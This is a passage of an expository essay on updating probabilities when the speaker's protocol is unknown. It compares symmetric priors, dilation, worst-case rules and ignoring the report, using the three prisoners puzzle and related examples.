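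Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If the woman gives the gym bag a probability of 0.2, she multiplies the others by 0.8, so the kitchen, study, car and office go from 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.32, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.08. The name fits because the step reverses conditioning. If she then looks in the bag and finds nothing, conditioning restores her original probabilities. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice, chiefly that discovering new possibilities shouldn't change a person's preferences between bets on the old ones.

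The rule doesn't specify how probable the gym bag is, and it can give the wrong ratios if the discovery bears on the old possibilities. Thinking of the bag may remind her that she went to the gym straight from the office, which makes the office more likely than she had supposed. A defender can answer that she has both noticed a possibility and remembered a fact, and that the rule covers only the noticing. This answer is reasonable, but as with the Bayesian reply to Yablo, one can always find some extra piece of evidence to explain why the ratios moved. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalized the theory so that a discovery can also rule out some old possibilities.

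An unforeseen report is harder to handle than a forgotten hiding place, because it splits the old worlds instead of adding new ones. Once prisoner a realizes that jailers sometimes bring blankets, each of his three worlds divides into one with a blanket and one without. Karni and Vierø's rule sensibly keeps w_a, w_b and w_c equally probable as the space grows. But a's chances now depend on how likely the jailer was to bring a blanket in each world, which he can't work out from the old ratios.

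## Updating when the protocol is unknown

Prisoner a may know everything the jailer could say but have no idea how the jailer would choose between two true answers. He then knows that the naive space can mislead him, but he can't fill in the probabilities that the sophisticated space requires.

Even with those probabilities, the sophisticated space may take too much computation or memory to use. In Grünwald and Halpern's example of 100 people who may have a disease, there are 2^100 worlds, or about 10^30, before adding a model of the speaker. A computer program starts with every world equally probable and receives statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease". To condition in the naive space, it only has to rule worlds out, but it can't list that many. It could instead store the statements and treat every world that fits them all as possible. But checking whether a world fits a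 long list of statements may be hard, and the list may become too long to store.

A protocol adds many more probabilities to specify. Suppose the program will receive one of the 9,900 statements of the form "person i is sick or person j is healthy". A full protocol gives the probability of receiving each statement in each world where it is true. Each statement is true in three quarters of the worlds, so the protocol consists of about 10^34 probabilities. If the speaker followed a simple rule, the description could be shorter, but the program would have to be given the rule.

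### A prior over protocols

A Bayesian can treat the protocol as another unknown. For prisoner a, the unknown is p, the probability that the jailer names b if a is going to live. If a knew p, his chance of living after hearing "b" would be p/(1 + p). If he has only an opinion about p, let m be the average value of p under that opinion. The probability that he lives and hears "b" is then m/3, and his chance of living after hearing "b" is m/(1 + m). If his opinion treats the two names alike, so that p is as likely to be 0.8 as 0.2, then m is 1/2 and his chance is 1/3, even if he doesn't believe that the jailer tosses a coin.

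He should not average p/(1 + p) itself. If he thinks every value of p equally likely, that average is about 0.31. It is too low because it ignores the fact that the jailer is more likely to say "b" if p is high, so hearing "b" is evidence for a higher p.

Treating the names alike is justified if a knows nothing that distinguishes b from c. Swapping their names would then leave his evidence unchanged, so any preference between p and 1 − p would be arbitrary. This is a good argument, but prisoners in the same prison usually know something about each other. If a suspects that the jailer would rather say "c", and m is 0.3, his chance is 0.23 after "b" and 0.41 after "c".

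Many pairs of protocols are not symmetric. Suppose a passer-by knows that the woman with two cards holds at least one ace, and overhears her say that she has the ace of spades. Somebody either asked her about that card, which makes the probability of two aces 1/3, or asked her to name an ace, which makes it 1/5. Swapping the suits does not turn one question into the other. Giving the two questions equal weight yields 3/11, but equal weight has little to recommend it except convenience.

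Two opinions about p can give a the same chance after the first report but different chances later. Suppose a learns that the jailer was once before free to name either b or c, and named b. If a was certain that the jailer tosses a fair coin, his chance stays at 1/3 after either name. If he thought every value of p equally likely, m rises to 2/3, and his chance becomes 2/5 after "b" and 1/4 after "c".

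Statisticians use priors of this kind for missing data. Grünwald and Halpern mention a method by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein (1999) that puts a prior on how far the protocol departs from coarsening at random. In the drug trial where 450 patients improved, 250 didn't and 300 dropped out, if the drug would have helped a share s of the dropouts, it helps a share 0.45 + 0.3s of all patients. Under coarsening at random, s is 9/14 and the overall share is 64%, while a prior for s with mean 1/2 gives an expected share of 60%.

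### Keeping every protocol

Someone who distrusts all such priors can condition under every possible protocol instead. Before the jailer speaks, a's chance of living is 1/3 whatever p is. After the jailer names either prisoner, it can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on p. This person therefore knows in advance that hearing either name will replace the single figure of 1/3 with that whole range.

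Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this method the generalized Bayes rule and its effect dilation. A set of possible reports dilates an event if every report in the set widens the event's range of probabilities. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, cite de Cooman and Zaffalon (2004) for the approach of tracking every strategy the speaker might have.

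People disagree about whether dilation is a defect. One defence is that a never knew the jailer's habits. Before the jailer answered, this ignorance didn't matter because a's chance was the same for every p, but after the answer it did. Peter Walley gives a similar example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, perhaps always matching it or always differing from it. Before seeing the first toss, an observer gives the second a 1/2 chance of heads. After seeing it, she can't rule out any probability for the second, and it would be odd to call this a mistake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) accept that dilation can be quite reasonable in such cases, but they find that it works badly with a common rule for making decisions.

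That rule, minimax, judges each action by its worst expected result over all the probabilities being considered. Suppose prisoner a can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $6 if he lives. Before the jailer speaks, the ticket is worth $2 under every protocol, so a would buy it. After the jailer names either of the other prisoners, the ticket could be worth anything from nothing to $3, depending on the protocol, so he refuses it under minimax. If he foresees this, he should be willing to pay up to $1 to keep the jailer quiet. Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out this willingness to pay to remain ignorant, and took it as evidence against applying minimax separately after each report.

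Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. The prisoners puzzle illustrates all three. Dempster's rule finds a's highest possible chance of living by dividing the largest probability of "a lives and the jailer names b" by the largest probability of "the jailer names b", which gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. His lowest possible chance is also 1/2. The Geometric rule uses the smallest probabilities instead and gives 0 for both. Neither rule dilates, but each gives the same answer for "c" as for "b", so each fails the averaging test. A bookmaker could exploit anyone who used either rule.

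Each rule's assumption about the jailer changes with the name he gives. Dempster's rule gives the naive answer of 1/2, which can't be correct for both names under any single assumption about the jailer. Gong and Meng trace the paradox to assumptions that are each plausible but can't all hold together. They conclude that no automatic rule can resolve an ambiguity in the model, so the user has to judge which rule fits. For prisoner a, this favours the dilated range over the other two answers, though the range still doesn't settle whether he should buy the ticket.

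### Preparing for the worst protocol

Van Ommen and colleagues look for a single set of probabilities that is safe whatever the protocol. They imagine a game between a quizmaster, who picks the protocol, and a contestant, who chooses what probabilities to announce after each report. Both know the prior and the list of possible reports, and neither sees the other's choice. A world is drawn at random from the prior, the quizmaster makes a true report, and the contestant pays a penalty that depends on her announced probabilities and the actual world. She tries to minimize her expected penalty, and he tries to maximize it.

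In one of their examples, the quizmaster throws a fair die and can say either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. He has a choice only when he throws a 3 or a 4. If he chooses between the two reports with equal probability in those cases, 6,000 throws produce about 3,000 reports of {1, 2, 3, 4}: 1,000 from throws of 1, 1,000 from throws of 2, and 500 each from throws of 3 and 4.

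| Result | Naive probability after {1, 2, 3, 4} | Probability if he chooses fairly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The contestant should announce the figures in the last column even if she has no idea how the quizmaster chooses. Suppose her penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the actual result. If she announces the mirror image of these figures after {3, 4, 5, 6}, she gives a 3 or a 4 probability 1/6 whichever report she hears. The quizmaster's choice therefore can't affect her expected penalty, which is 2/3 × log₂ 3 + 1/3 × log₂ 6, or about 1.92. No other plan can guarantee a lower expected penalty, because these are the correct probabilities against a quizmaster who chooses fairly, and the correct probabilities have the lowest expected penalty. With naive conditioning, her penalty is exactly 2 on every throw.

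With the logarithmic penalty, the hardest protocol for the contestant gives each world the same probability after every report that leaves that world open. (There is a further condition for reports that the quizmaster never makes.) Van Ommen and colleagues call this reverse CAR, because it is coarsening at random with the roles of worlds and reports exchanged. In the prisoners puzzle, both names leave open the world in which prisoner a lives. His chance of living is therefore the same after either name, and by the law of total probability it must equal his prior of 1/3.

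The symmetric prior over protocols also gave 1/3, and van Ommen and colleagues say that a Bayesian can read their results as recommending a particular prior over protocols. But the recommended prior need not treat the names alike. Suppose the governor favoured a, so that a, b and c had chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of living. The worst-case rule keeps a at 1/2 after either name, as if the jailer named b with probability 1/3 when a lives. A prior that treats the names alike puts a at 3/5 after "b" and 3/7 after "c".

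The answer can also depend on the loss function, the formula for the penalty. Van Ommen and colleagues show this with a version of Monty Hall that splits one door in two. The prison problem has the same structure if the three men again have equal chances and the governor, if he pardons c, tosses a coin to decide whether to free him or exile him. "b will die" then leaves three worlds open, and "c will die" leaves two. With the logarithmic penalty, a's chance stays at 1/3 after either name. With the Brier penalty, summed over the worlds, it is 0.28 after "b" and 0.38 after "c". In both calculations, a knows the same things about the jailer, but the hardest jailer to face is different because the two penalties differ in how much more they penalize uncertainty among three worlds than between two.

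This reliance on the loss function is awkward for anyone who wants the probabilities to express an opinion and not just guide a bet. The best reply is that for some lists of reports the choice of loss function makes no difference. If every report leaves at most two worlds open, or if every report rules out exactly one world, the same protocol is hardest under every loss function that treats the worlds alike and meets a mild continuity condition. The original prisoners puzzle fits both descriptions. The second kind of list belongs to a wider class defined by matroids, mathematical structures used to study dependence. Every list outside these classes has some prior for which the logarithmic and Brier answers differ, leaving aside lists that split into separate problems or include one report that entails another. The two answers agree for the fair die but would disagree for some loaded die.

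Van Ommen and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the logarithmic penalty. If a gambler bets repeatedly, spreads all her capital over the possible worlds and reinvests her winnings, the safest plan under that penalty is also the safest for her, whatever the payoffs.

Few speakers try to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper wants to sell copies, and a used-car dealer wants to sell the car. The worst-case rule limits the listener's expected penalty against any speaker, but it will usually do worse than a rule based on a good guess about the speaker.

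### Ignoring the report

A doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. She knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but she has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, prove that this is the best plan by the minimax rule under the following conditions:

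- The doctor has a definite prior for the disease, but as far as she knows, the address could be related to it in any way at all.
- She has no probabilities for these possible relations.
- The cost of a wrong treatment depends on the disease and the treatment, but not on the address.

If a doctor always gives the treatment that is best under her prior, her expected loss is the same however a patient's address and disease are related. They may be unrelated, in which case no plan that uses the address can do better. So every other plan has a worst case at least as bad as hers. Her average loss will also equal the loss she expects under her prior.

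The first condition is stronger than necessary. Grünwald and Halpern show in their game-theoretic paper that ignoring the report is still optimal if, for each prior the agent considers possible, at least one of the relations she considers possible makes the report irrelevant. This covers any decision of prisoner a's whose outcome depends only on whether he lives. The jailer might toss a coin, which would make the name irrelevant to a's fate, so a should buy the $1 ticket whichever name he hears.

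It doesn't cover a guess about which of the three men will live, because "b will die" is relevant to that guess under every truthful protocol. Similarly, if a game-show host must always show a goat and offer the switch, a contestant who ignores the open door and picks one of the three at random wins half as often as one who always switches.

Grünwald and Halpern use two games against a bookmaker to explain why a's best plan before the jailer spoke differed from his best choice afterwards. In the first, the bookmaker picks the protocol before anyone hears the name, and a does best to ignore the name. In the second, the bookmaker picks the protocol after hearing the name. He can set p at 0 after "b" and at 1 after "c", so that a is certain to die either way. Against this opponent, a is right to condition under every protocol and refuse the ticket. But no single jailer behaves like that. The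 jailer had his habits before a asked, so the first game describes a's position better, and dilation alone gives him no good reason to refuse the ticket.

Walley reaches a different conclusion because he compares plans differently. He considers one plan at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every protocol. By that standard, conditioning under every protocol is the correct rule.

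An opponent who knows the report can also use it to set the stakes. Suppose a forecaster hears "yes" or "no" about an event with probability 1/2, from a source whose reliability she doesn't know, and a wrong forecast costs $2 if the report was false but $1 if it was true. If she always forecasts "yes", her expected cost could be as high as $1. If she instead follows the report with probability 1/3 and contradicts it otherwise, her expected cost is 67 cents however reliable the source is, so ignoring the report is no longer optimal.

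Worse, the opponent may decide whether to bet at all. Suppose the jailer names c whenever he can, and a bookmaker who knows this offers the ticket to a only after hearing "b". Then a buys it only when he is certain to die. Grünwald and Halpern mention opponents with this freedom but leave them for later work.

Ignoring a report also conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent with a single prior always expects to do at least as well by using free information as by ignoring it. Grünwald and Halpern accept the theorem for people whose prior expresses their real opinions, but doubt its relevance to statisticians who adopt a uniform prior for convenience. In their example, an agent with such a prior has seen four past cases and has to predict a yes-or-no fact from a report that is actually unrelated to it. The fact and the report are each as likely to be "yes" as "no",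 and the loss from a wrong "yes" is 1.4 times the loss from a wrong "no". The agent mistakes chance patterns in the four cases for real ones and predicts "yes" too often. Grünwald and Halpern put the extra loss at about 14%, though a direct count of the cases gives about 11%. But if the report always matches the fact, the same agent predicts correctly every time, while someone who ignores the report is wrong half the time.

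### What each approach costs

When the three prisoners start with equal chances, the symmetric prior, the worst-case rule and ignoring the name all leave a's chance at 1/3. They give different answers when the governor favours a, so that the prisoners' starting chances are 1/2 for a and 1/3 and 1/6 for the other two.

| Approach | a's chance after "b" | a's chance after "c" | What it assumes | What it gives up |
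|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prior that treats the names alike | 3/5 | 3/7 | a has good reason for his opinion of the jailer | Protection if that opinion is wrong |
| Keeping every protocol | 0 to 3/4 | 0 to 3/5 | The true protocol is among those considered | A single probability, and often a clear decision |
| The worst-case rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | A known list of reports and, in general, a loss function | Accuracy with speakers who aren't opponents |
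| Ignoring the name | 1/2 | 1/2 | The name might be irrelevant, and the stakes don't depend on it | Anything the name could have taught him |

The last two rows give a the same chance of living but differ on the other men. After "b will die", the worst-case rule raises c's chance to 1/2, whereas someone who literally ignored the report would still give b a 1/3 chance of living.

Most people know something about the speaker that they can use to narrow the list of protocols. Suppose the used-car dealer knows the results of all three tests but nothing else about the car, and tells the buyer only that it passed the brake test. The probability that the car is sound could be as low as 0.18, if the dealer says this only when the car failed the other two tests, or as high as 0.89, if he says it only when the car passed all three. If the buyer ignores the dealer, the probability stays at 1/2. A buyer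 who can still question the dealer can ask for the other two results, and needs none of the four approaches.
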